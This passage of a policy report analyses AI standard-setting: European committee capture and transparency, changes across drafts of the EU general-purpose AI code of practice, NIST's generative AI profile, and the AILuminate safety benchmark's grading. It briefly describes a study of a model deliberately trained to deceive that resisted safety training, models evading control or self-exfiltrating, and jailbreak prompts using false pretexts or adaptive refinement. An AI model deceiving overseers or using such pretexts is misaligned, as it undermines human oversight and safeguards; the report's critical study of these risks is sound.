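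Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of the national bodies that hold the votes. One expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to share a line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry representatives made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch national committees on AI. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards.

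Public-interest groups have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of this work. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI, and ETUC receives €366,000.

The evidence for capture is stronger for the content of the standards than for the growth of the programme. Hallensleben said many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, and a large provider gains from a standard that lets it choose its own criteria. It is less obvious what such a firm would gain from a standard for AI ethicists or a method for measuring environmental impact. Those projects look more like a committee's attempt to accommodate many people's concerns, though the public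 record doesn't show who proposed them.

### Who checks the drafts

The Commission usually relies on outside consultants to help assess harmonised standards, and it used the consultancy EY for earlier ones. For the AI Act, it decided to use its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. It had confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that EY, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards.

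This removes one conflict of interest but creates a milder one. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and five of them come from an AI Office unit that also supplies expertise for the assessments. They advise the committee on what the law requires, and their unit later helps judge the resulting standards. The Commission argues that early involvement prevents late rejections, which were common when it relied on consultants. It now plans to assess every requested standard before the enquiry begins.

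In late 2025 the Commission reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard and listed the improvements it would need before it could become a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began to rewrite it extensively. Early review can catch a weak clause before firms rely on it, but each rewrite takes time, and the committee is already late.

People outside the process still have trouble checking any of this. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, working documents or members' affiliations, and asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished text, so the public's right to see EU law does not extend to working papers. It added that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected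 the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, saying they would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs.

The last point is reasonable, but it concerns who may take part. A committee can include industry experts and still disclose whom they work for. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, in a letter of 30 April 2026 titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but judged that important questions about transparency remained. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but she noted that it took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

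On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed reforms in a draft Standardisation Regulation of 6 October. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the draft would set clearer deadlines, increase transparency, make some standards free to read, and allow more use of alternatives when standards are not available. It also aims to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

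## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other firms build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

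The act states these extra duties in a few lines, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and security in 40 pages and ten commitments. While JTC 21's programme was growing, the code's drafters cut the number of risks that every signatory must assess from six to four, but they made many of the surrounding duties stricter.

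The code's core safety goal comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which predates every draft. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

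Signing the code is voluntary and has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because signatories get no presumption of conformity. The code's text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in their own way and may face heightened scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

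### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Around 1,000 others took part, including model providers, academics, civil society organisations and representatives of member states (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

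Work on the code began in October 2024. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. The drafters read these comments, held workshops and decided what to change. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they hoped for "broad agreement on the structure and principles", but they did not need consensus. The Commission and the member states then had to approve the finished text, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) noted.

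This arrangement makes it easier to remove clauses. In a consensus committee, a clause's sponsor can usually hold up its deletion. Here the sponsor could object in writing, in workshops and at working-group meetings, but the drafters decided. The process was also fairly quick. The drafters published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began. JTC 21 missed its first deadline by much longer.

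The speed left participants little time to comment. They had from 19 December to 15 January for the second draft, and from 11 to 30 March for the third. Civil society groups could take part in the working groups throughout, but providers also had dedicated workshops from an early stage, which gave them an extra opportunity to put their case. In March 2025, the drafters were still planning to invite civil society groups to additional workshops.

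The process was much more open than JTC 21's in one respect. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes notes that explain the main changes and summarise the comments behind them, so outsiders can see some of what providers asked for and how the drafters responded. The final text has no such notes, which makes its most disputed change harder to explain.

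### What changed between the drafts

The number of main duties on systemic risk rose and then fell by almost half.

| Version | Published | Main duties on systemic risk | Performance indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 17 | Planned |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 | Provisional |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 | Dropped |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 | None |

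These figures exaggerate the narrowing, because the drafters merged many duties instead of deleting them. For instance, the second draft had separate commitments on notifying the AI Office, keeping documents and informing the public, and the final text covers all three within other commitments. Comparing the first two drafts with the final text shows the narrowing more accurately.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
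|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Partly within loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Provider must screen for it, then decides |
| Privacy and surveillance | Optional | Provider must consider them | Provider must screen for them, then decides |
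| External evaluation before release | Independent expert assessment | Mandatory if a model meets set criteria | Mandatory, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Duty to report | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Pages on systemic risk | About 19 | About 41 | 40 |

"Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final chapter is about as long as the equivalent part of the second draft, even counting its cover page and glossary, so the drafters shortened the list of risks but not the text. Much of the detail is now in appendices on how to evaluate and secure a model.

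The drafters also adjusted the risks that stayed on the list. They added accidents to the weapons category, which had covered only attacks. They dropped "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" from the manipulation category, where it fit poorly. It was peripheral, since it is hard to see how a provider could have tested for it.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could make AI progress faster and less predictable. The final text mentions models that improve themselves or create other models, but only as possible causes of humans losing control. If a provider used its models to double its pace of research while its staff could still shut them all down, the risk would have been covered by the first draft's list but would fit poorly in the final one. The provider would still have to tell the AI Office how it uses a model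 to develop others, so the regulator should at least learn about it.

LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, which gave providers more freedom in how they met the code's aims. The loss of performance indicators mattered less than it might seem, because many of them had measured paperwork, such as the percentage of commitments for which a firm had a written procedure. But one indicator would have given outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Under the final text, an "adequate number" of evaluators get "adequate" free access, which is harder to enforce.

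### Discrimination leaves the mandatory list

Both 2024 drafts had large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list, but the final code does not. Signatories must still consider discrimination when they list candidate risks. The list has five headings, one of which is fundamental rights, and the examples they must draw on also include privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. They examine whether each candidate meets the act's definition of systemic risk, and must describe this screening in a report to the AI Office.

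The final code lets providers judge whether discrimination is a systemic risk, whereas the second draft required them to treat it as one. Take a hypothetical model that ranks women's job applications below men's and is used by hundreds of recruitment tools. Under the second draft, its provider had to analyse the risk of discrimination and define an unacceptable level. Under the final code, the provider must consider discrimination but could conclude that, because older and weaker models show the same bias, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and needs no further analysis. The AI Office could read this reasoning and disagree, but it would have to argue why the reasoning is wrong.

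Even if the provider accepts that an unlisted risk is systemic, it has more freedom than it would with one of the four listed risks. It must define measurable tiers for the listed risks based on what the model can do, but it can use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

The main argument that this weakened the code is that the act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The second draft also gave a good reason to address discrimination at the model level, namely that a flaw there can pass to many downstream products. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a similar point about models in general in response to the third draft. She compared them to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards rather than only certifying each vehicle built around them. She also said the code should reflect the interests of people subject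 to AI products.

The argument for a short list starts from the same definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The second draft itself attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its capabilities. A biased recruitment tool can also do harm without an advanced model, but helping an amateur build a biological weapon probably requires unusual capability.

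There is also a practical argument for a short list of risks. The final code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. At that minimum, one team testing risks in turn would need 16 weeks for four risks and 24 weeks for six. Teams can work in parallel, but providers told the drafters that there were still few outside assessors. A longer list might therefore have diluted safety work by making tests of the most severe risks shallower. A regulator can also check a measurable tier for a listed risk more easily than a general promise to respect rights.

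Some critics of the code's list of risks did not want more rights added to it. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, repeated the company's objections to the list in the first draft. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

On balance, the change removed something central, because protecting fundamental rights is part of the act's stated goal. The objection about capabilities has some force, but it was as good a reason to define the risk more narrowly as to remove it. The best defence of the removal is that providers of recruitment tools and other high-risk systems have their own duties to prevent discrimination. That defence weakened when the EU postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

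The drafters' reasons for the change are less clear. They may have given in to pressure or concluded that the risk did not fit the legal definition. The AI Office had suggested in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. Without notes on the final changes, the text fits any of these explanations.

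Elsewhere in the chapter, some protections for rights became stronger. The first draft only said that signatories "may" identify risks such as privacy infringements, while the final code requires them to screen for such risks and report how they did it. The drafters also strengthened the treatment of rights in incident reporting.

### Outside evaluators

Some participants wanted strict, mandatory external testing before release, while others thought it should be entirely voluntary. The second draft required external testing only for models that met certain criteria, and let providers rely on internal tests if they could not find a qualified assessor.

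External evaluation is the default in the final code. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the provider, with two exceptions. A provider can go without external evaluators if it searches early and fails to appoint anyone suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. It can also skip external evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as an existing reference model.

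Under the second exception, a reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, but any model already on the market when the code came out can also qualify if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore avoid external evaluation by scoring no higher on simple benchmarks than an older one that nobody had fully assessed. This weakness should matter little at the frontier, where new models usually outscore old ones, but it could matter for providers some way behind.

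After release, providers must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, compared with the 60-day notification period in the second draft. The drafters seem to have strengthened this part of the code, even though providers had asked them to loosen it.

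### What providers must report

Providers must send the AI Office a report on each model that explains its risks, the evaluation results and why they decided to proceed. The second draft required this report by the time the model went on sale and encouraged firms to send it two weeks earlier. The final code drops that encouragement and lets a provider send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the firm is acting in good faith and receives an interim report with the main justification. The AI Office might therefore not see the full evidence until after the public has started using the model. This weakens a central check only slightly, because neither version gave the AI Office a right to approve the model first.

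Incident reporting became much stricter. The second draft had no fixed deadlines, but the final code gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. Providers must keep the records for at least five years instead of one.

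The 15-day category includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The second draft had left these out of the incidents that signatories should concentrate on identifying, because others were easier to spot. The code therefore gained a deadline for reporting rights violations, even as discrimination was removed from the list of risks to assess in advance. The deadline is useful but doesn't make up for the removal, because a firm that hasn't tested for discrimination is less likely to notice it.

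Two other changes reduced openness. Whistleblower protection had been a commitment with its own indicators, but it became a set of examples of a healthy risk culture. EU law still protects whistleblowers. The second draft also assumed that providers would publish a redacted version of each model report, whereas the final code asks them to publish a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

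### Risk levels and models used in-house

Two less prominent changes affect the core safety goal more directly. The second draft required providers to define risk tiers on a scale comparable across firms "where possible", and to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final code has no common scale. Each provider sets and explains its own tiers, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The draft standard on risk management has the same gap.

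The other change concerns models that a provider uses internally before selling them. The second draft required a fully documented assessment before any deployment, "internally or externally". The final code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market or when certain later changes occur. During development, the provider runs lighter tests at points that it chooses and justifies.

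This seems to erode something central. The act covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from selling it, and a model that evades human control could do so inside the company that built it. While a model is still inside the company, the final code does require providers to secure it against theft and against copying itself out, to report serious incidents, as they must at every stage, and to stop if they judge the risk unacceptable. But they may have much less evidence for that judgement than they would have had under the second draft.

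### Did the drafts go beyond the act?

Providers complained that the drafts asked for more than the law did. They feared mandatory external assessment would amount to pre-approval, which the act does not require for these models. They had much the same objection to sending model reports to the AI Office, and some respondents thought having to estimate computing power before training would be a new obligation.

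The objection to external assessment had some merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and test them against attack, but it doesn't mention external assessors. The drafters relied on their reading of a recital, part of the act's introductory text. The objection about computing power was weaker. The drafters replied that a company was unlikely to start such an expensive training run without a reasonable estimate of the computing power it would use.

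The drafters accepted some objections. The first draft would have required firms to send the AI Office the same report they used for internal decisions. Respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before it began. The drafters agreed that this could happen, removed the requirement, and asked instead for the reasoning behind each decision. That was probably a good trade, because a rule that discouraged staff from looking for dangers would have undermined the code's purpose.

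This record only partly supports the idea that industry captured the drafting. Providers won concessions on reporting, but the code kept external evaluation and made it the default.

### Signing, enforcement and revision

A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025) reported that several leading technology companies had signed the code or said they would. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements, including the duty to assess systemic risk, but the AI Office has to judge that company's methods without an agreed list of steps to compare them with.

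The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them right away. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, enforcement begins after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. Models on the market before August 2025 therefore have until August 2027. The AI Office has had its powers over newer models for only months, so it is too early to tell whether the shorter list has made the duties easier to enforce.

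In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that supervising AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with limited human oversight, takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. They also think the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities could slow intervention. They credit the code with extensive measures against misuse, which the act itself says little about, but find the act lacking on the fairness of agents' decisions. If they are right, the final code is strongest on misuse and leaves more to providers on discrimination, where the act is also weak.

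The AI Office can encourage updates to the code as the technology and its risks change, and Hugging Face welcomed the third draft's provision for regular updates. Under the preamble to that draft, however, an update would apply only to signatories who signed it, so a company that had accepted four mandatory risks could decline to accept a fifth.

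## NIST's generative AI profile and the AILuminate safety benchmark

In 2024, a year before the EU's drafters published their shorter list of risks, NIST kept all 12 risks from the public draft of its generative AI guidance but cut the number of recommended actions by about half. The same year, MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, expanded its chatbot safety test from seven kinds of hazard to twelve. Both are voluntary, but comparing the versions of each shows how the changes affected the treatment of the most severe risks.

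### The same 12 risks and half the actions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of any AI system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write a companion to the framework, known as a profile, for generative AI. JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon* reports that a public working group of more than 2,500 members developed the draft. NIST published it in April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), came out in late July.

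The draft of NIST's generative AI profile had more than 400 actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI safety and standards*. The final text has "just over 200", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
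| Risks | 12 | 12 |
| Actions | More than 400 | Just over 200 |
| Pages describing the risks | About 8 | About 10 |
| Pages of actions | About 52 | About 35 |
| Minimum set of actions | Marked "foundational" | No such marking |
| Weapons | Access to information | Access to information and design capabilities |
| AI systems with misaligned goals | Named in one risk definition | Not named in any risk definition |

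NIST made these cuts within eight weeks of the comment deadline. It could move that quickly because it did not need the agreement of the people who had proposed the actions.

NIST removed less guidance than the drop in the number of actions suggests. The first two groups of actions, on legal compliance and company policy, shrank from 14 actions to three, but several of the missing actions reappear elsewhere in the final text. The remaining three include a policy of testing a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, before and after release, with both internal and external evaluations. That policy is closer to the core safety goal than many of the original actions, such as connecting new AI policies to existing ones.

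Some wording became weaker between NIST's public draft and the final text. The draft's actions included disclosing the use of generative AI to end users, while the final text only suggests that firms "consider" it. The draft also included an action to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In the final text, an action on data policies mentions such information only as something to take into consideration. These changes matter less than they would in a harmonised standard because the document is voluntary, but a buyer or regulator who borrowed the final text would get the weaker wording.

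### Did the severe risks lose space?

The final profile gives weapons about as much space in its description of risks as the draft did. Its definition is broader, covering AI systems that help people design a weapon as well as those that help them find information about one, but its tone is more reassuring. The draft reported that testers had persuaded GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to give general information on unconventional weapons, including potentially vulnerable targets. The final text omits this example. Both versions cite research that found language models little better than a search engine for planning a biological attack, but that research tested models available by early 2024.

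Actions on weapons are fairly prominent too. In the final text, 17 of the 97 actions under "govern" and "map", the first two of the framework's four functions, are tagged for weapons. These 17 include planning tests for dangerous capabilities before developing a highly capable model, setting minimum thresholds for approving a release, and preparing to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable.

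Information integrity, which covers misinformation and disinformation, has 29 of the 97. Some of its actions, such as adding modules on "digital content transparency" to training programmes, are only remotely connected to severe harm. NIST attributes this emphasis to the working group's decision to limit itself to governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where digital content came from). The actions therefore mostly address those four subjects. This is an example of a committee's choice of topics shaping what a document covers, although the tags don't show how much work each action takes.

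The clearest loss concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The draft included "misalignment" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under the risk called Human-AI Configuration. It described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques did not stop it. The final definition and description of that risk omit both the behaviours and the experiment.

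NIST says the final text covers only risks with existing evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. This rule is reasonable for a document aimed at ordinary companies, which need advice they can use now, but it is a less convincing reason to drop a risk that the draft had supported with an experiment. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, so the experiment did not show that models would learn to deceive on their own. It did show that a developer could find deception in a model and fail to remove it, which seems worth a warning.

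Dropping this risk is probably safety erosion by the definition used here, because a firm could now work through all 12 risks without asking whether its system might pursue the wrong goals. Scope creep was not the cause, since NIST was shortening the document at the time. It kept environmental impacts, even though NIST acknowledges in the final text that there is no agreed method for estimating them.

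### Nothing comes first

In the draft, NIST marked some groups of actions as "foundational" and described them as the minimum a firm should do. The final text's guide to its tables has no such marking. It lets firms decide which actions apply to them, and says they may wish to direct resources towards the most severe and likely harms.

The minimum set would have been useful if NIST had reserved it for the most important protections. But the draft marked all of its first three groups as foundational, including the 14 actions on compliance and policy. A company with limited staff could have spent months on this minimum before testing anything. Removing the mark therefore did less harm than it might seem, although a shorter minimum would have been better than none. Each firm now decides what matters most, as with the European draft on risk management.

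NIST also gave severe risks more attention by addressing them in a separate document. On the day it published the final profile, it released the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft for developers of powerful models. According to the Department of Commerce, the draft contains seven recommended approaches to preventing misuse, including for biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. In a specialised document, these risks don't compete with copyright or energy use for readers' attention, but a company that reads only the general profile may never see the draft.

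### When the government sets the scope

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile in January 2025, and in June the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the administration used its AI Action Plan to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. The instruction did not name the profile. In April 2026, NIST's website still listed the profile under its original authors, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024).

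Making the same changes to the profile would affect at least three of its 12 risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. A shorter list wouldn't by itself fix dilution, because deleting a risk doesn't strengthen the guidance on those that remain, and the instruction didn't ask NIST to use the space for weapons or cyber attacks. Some of the deleted material would also be hard to call peripheral, since discrimination by an AI system harms people directly and the profile's discussion of false information covers impersonation for fraud.

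This narrowing is clearly political, because the instruction came before any revision. The removal of misalignment between the 2024 drafts is harder to trace, because the Biden administration had asked for the document, a large working group had identified the risks, and NIST's staff had the final say. The 2025 instruction was at least public and had an identifiable author, so anyone who thinks it makes people less safe knows whom to hold responsible.

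### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

Unlike NIST's profile, which advises firms to test their systems, AILuminate is itself a test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which MLCommons developed with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes AI testing. Anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. The group chose the hazards by consensus and held no public comment period.

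The process starts with an assessment standard that defines an unacceptable answer for each of 12 hazards. Under the weapons hazard, for instance, a chatbot may describe nerve gas but may not help or encourage someone to make it. MLCommons then paid three suppliers to write prompts designed to draw out unacceptable answers. Half the prompts imitate people who ask directly for something harmful, and the rest imitate people who know a little about AI safety and invent an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

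The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass, and provides a separate practice set of the same size. The chatbot gets each prompt once, with no follow-up.

Several language models then judge the answers, somewhat like a jury. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that human raters had labelled, with three raters for each answer and a majority vote. It can also adjust how cautious each judge is by using the entropy of its verdict, a measure of uncertainty:

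*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigns to each verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". With natural logarithms, a 99 percent probability on one verdict gives an entropy of about 0.06, and an even split gives 0.69. MLCommons tuned the system to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges classify as unsafe. AILuminate compares this with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A chatbot is "Very Good" if its score is at most half the reference score, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" above that. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, 0.1 percent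 unsafe answers, which no system had reached when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

Unlike the European draft on risk management, this method sets the same limits for everyone, but most of the limits change with the industry's performance. The rules guarantee at least two small open models a grade of "Good" or better, however unsafe the whole field is. This keeps the targets achievable and should raise them as models improve. It also means that a buyer can use a "Good" grade to compare a chatbot with others, but can learn very little from it about whether the chatbot is safe enough to use.

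### From seven tested hazards to twelve

Version 0.5 of the benchmark, which Vidgen and colleagues described in 2024, defined 13 hazard categories but tested only seven: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. Version 1.0 added tests for privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content and specialised advice. The specialised advice category covers health, law, finance and elections. Elections had previously been a separate category.

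The five hazards classed as physical in version 1.0 were all in the earlier test, where they made up five of seven hazards. In version 1.0 they are five of twelve. Whether that counts as scope creep depends on the starting point. The new categories had been planned since version 0.5, so the group mostly finished what it had set out to do. But copyright infringement and defamation are far from what most people mean by AI safety, and the group calls version 1.0 a "risk and reliability" benchmark.

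The test also improved as it expanded. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of version 0.5 had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for version 1.0. A chatbot's result on weapons could therefore be more trustworthy in the later version, even though weapons made up a smaller share of the test.

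The working group also excluded environmental impact as untestable, though NIST had kept it despite the lack of an agreed method. It left bias for a later version while a separate team tried to measure it. That team narrowed the problem to gender stereotypes, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender of the person described, and compared how positive or negative the answers were. Building a prototype before adding a category seems a good way to control scope, but a harm can then stay out of the benchmark because it is hard to measure, even if it is common.

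The omission of skilled attackers is more serious for the core safety goal. Neither type of simulated user adapts to the chatbot's defences, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who did would get many more unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. This gap matters most for the worst hazards, because someone trying to build a weapon is more likely to keep trying than someone who wants unlicensed song lyrics.

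It is unclear whether the extra hazards caused this gap. Money and expert time are limited, but the group funded the attack study alongside the wider test. Adaptive attacks are also difficult to standardise. PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one chatbot often failed on another, so a fair test might need different prompts for each.

The number of prompts is a simpler example of dilution. If a chatbot gives dangerous weapons advice once in every 1,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 weapons prompts has a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. If MLCommons had used the 5,000 prompts for the new hazards to test weapons advice instead, that chance would have been about 0.2 percent. The extra prompts would help less than this suggests, because the judges' false alarms could easily outnumber such rare failures.

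### How a good average can hide a bad result

The overall grade weights every unsafe answer equally across all 12 hazards, so a recipe for a nerve agent counts as much as legal advice without a disclaimer. In the hypothetical example below, the reference score comes from a model that gives ten unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts on every hazard.

| System | Unsafe answers on weapons | On specialised advice | On each of the other ten hazards | Overall rate | Overall grade | Weapons grade |
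|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | Good | Good |
| A | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% | Good | Poor |
| B | 20 | 200 | 3 | 2.1% | Fair | Fair |
| B with disclaimers | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0.4% | Very Good | Fair |

System A helps with weapons ten times as often as the reference system but still gets "Good" overall because it does better everywhere else. System B rises two grades by adding disclaimers to its advice, without changing its answers about weapons. Under the assessment standard, raters check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy, so the advice doesn't have to be correct.

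AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard, so anyone who reads the full report would notice both problems. But the overall grade is meant for people without technical knowledge who want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to buy a system, and they are the least likely to read further. The report would protect them better if it set a floor, for example by capping the overall grade at the grade for weapons, which would make System A "Poor".

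A floor would also have a drawback, because grading errors could make a decent system fail it. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades, and a category grade rests on only 1,000 answers. AILuminate also files each unsafe answer under the hazard of its prompt, so a chatbot that responds to a question about defamation by helping with another crime is marked down for defamation. Human reviewers could reduce this risk by checking every answer that the judges flag in the weapons category before the floor applies.

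Comparing systems with a reference doesn't fully cancel the judges' errors either. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the errors affect the reference too, which limits their effect on grades, but false alarms also make systems look more alike. Suppose the judges catch every unsafe answer but wrongly flag 2 percent of safe ones. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 3 percent would score 4.9 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 1 percent would score 3 percent. The chatbot would get "Fair" instead of the "Poor" it deserves for being three times as unsafe as the reference.

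### Does a safety score measure safety?

Even a benchmark without these problems might mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by comparing results on safety benchmarks with measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research focus on goals that can be separated from general capability.

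The finding is a useful warning, but a benchmark that correlates with capability can still have value. A more capable model may be safer in some ways, for example because it understands instructions better or makes fewer factual mistakes. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. Even if safety researchers worked only on problems that greater capability doesn't solve, they would still need to check that it had solved the others.

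*Safetywashing* came out before AILuminate 1.0, so it doesn't show whether that benchmark has the same weakness. If it does, the reference system makes it worse, because the reference models are small and a much larger chatbot could earn "Very Good" partly by being more capable. The larger chatbot's few unsafe answers might also be more dangerous, since a capable model can give better instructions, but AILuminate would give them no extra weight.

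The study also does not show that benchmarks get worse as they add topics, because it compared safety scores with capability rather than narrow benchmarks with broad ones. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, so researchers could test this more directly by checking whether scores on the five added hazards rise with capability more closely than scores on weapons or self-harm do. If so, the additions would be making the overall grade a worse measure of safety by tying it more closely to capability.

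## IPsec: optional features in an internet security standard

IPsec, the IETF's family of standards for protecting internet traffic, is much older than the AI documents from NIST and MLCommons. Paterson's *A Cryptographic Tour of the IPsec Standards* (2006) describes it as a popular way to secure communications and control access to networks. In 1999 two cryptographers warned that IPsec's many options would defeat its purpose, and one of the standard's authors defended most of them. By 2007 researchers had broken one of those options outright.

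### Two protocols and two modes

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that holds the sender's and receiver's addresses and a payload that holds the content. IPsec can encrypt a packet so that eavesdroppers cannot read it. It can also authenticate a packet, which lets the receiver check that it came from someone with the right key and that nobody altered it on the way.

IPsec protects packets with two protocols. The Authentication Header (AH) only authenticates, while the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) can encrypt, authenticate or do both. Each can run in transport mode, which keeps the original header and protects what comes after it, or in tunnel mode, which puts the whole original packet inside a new one with its own header. A company with two offices might put a gateway at the edge of each network and run a tunnel between them, so that an eavesdropper sees only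 the gateways' addresses.

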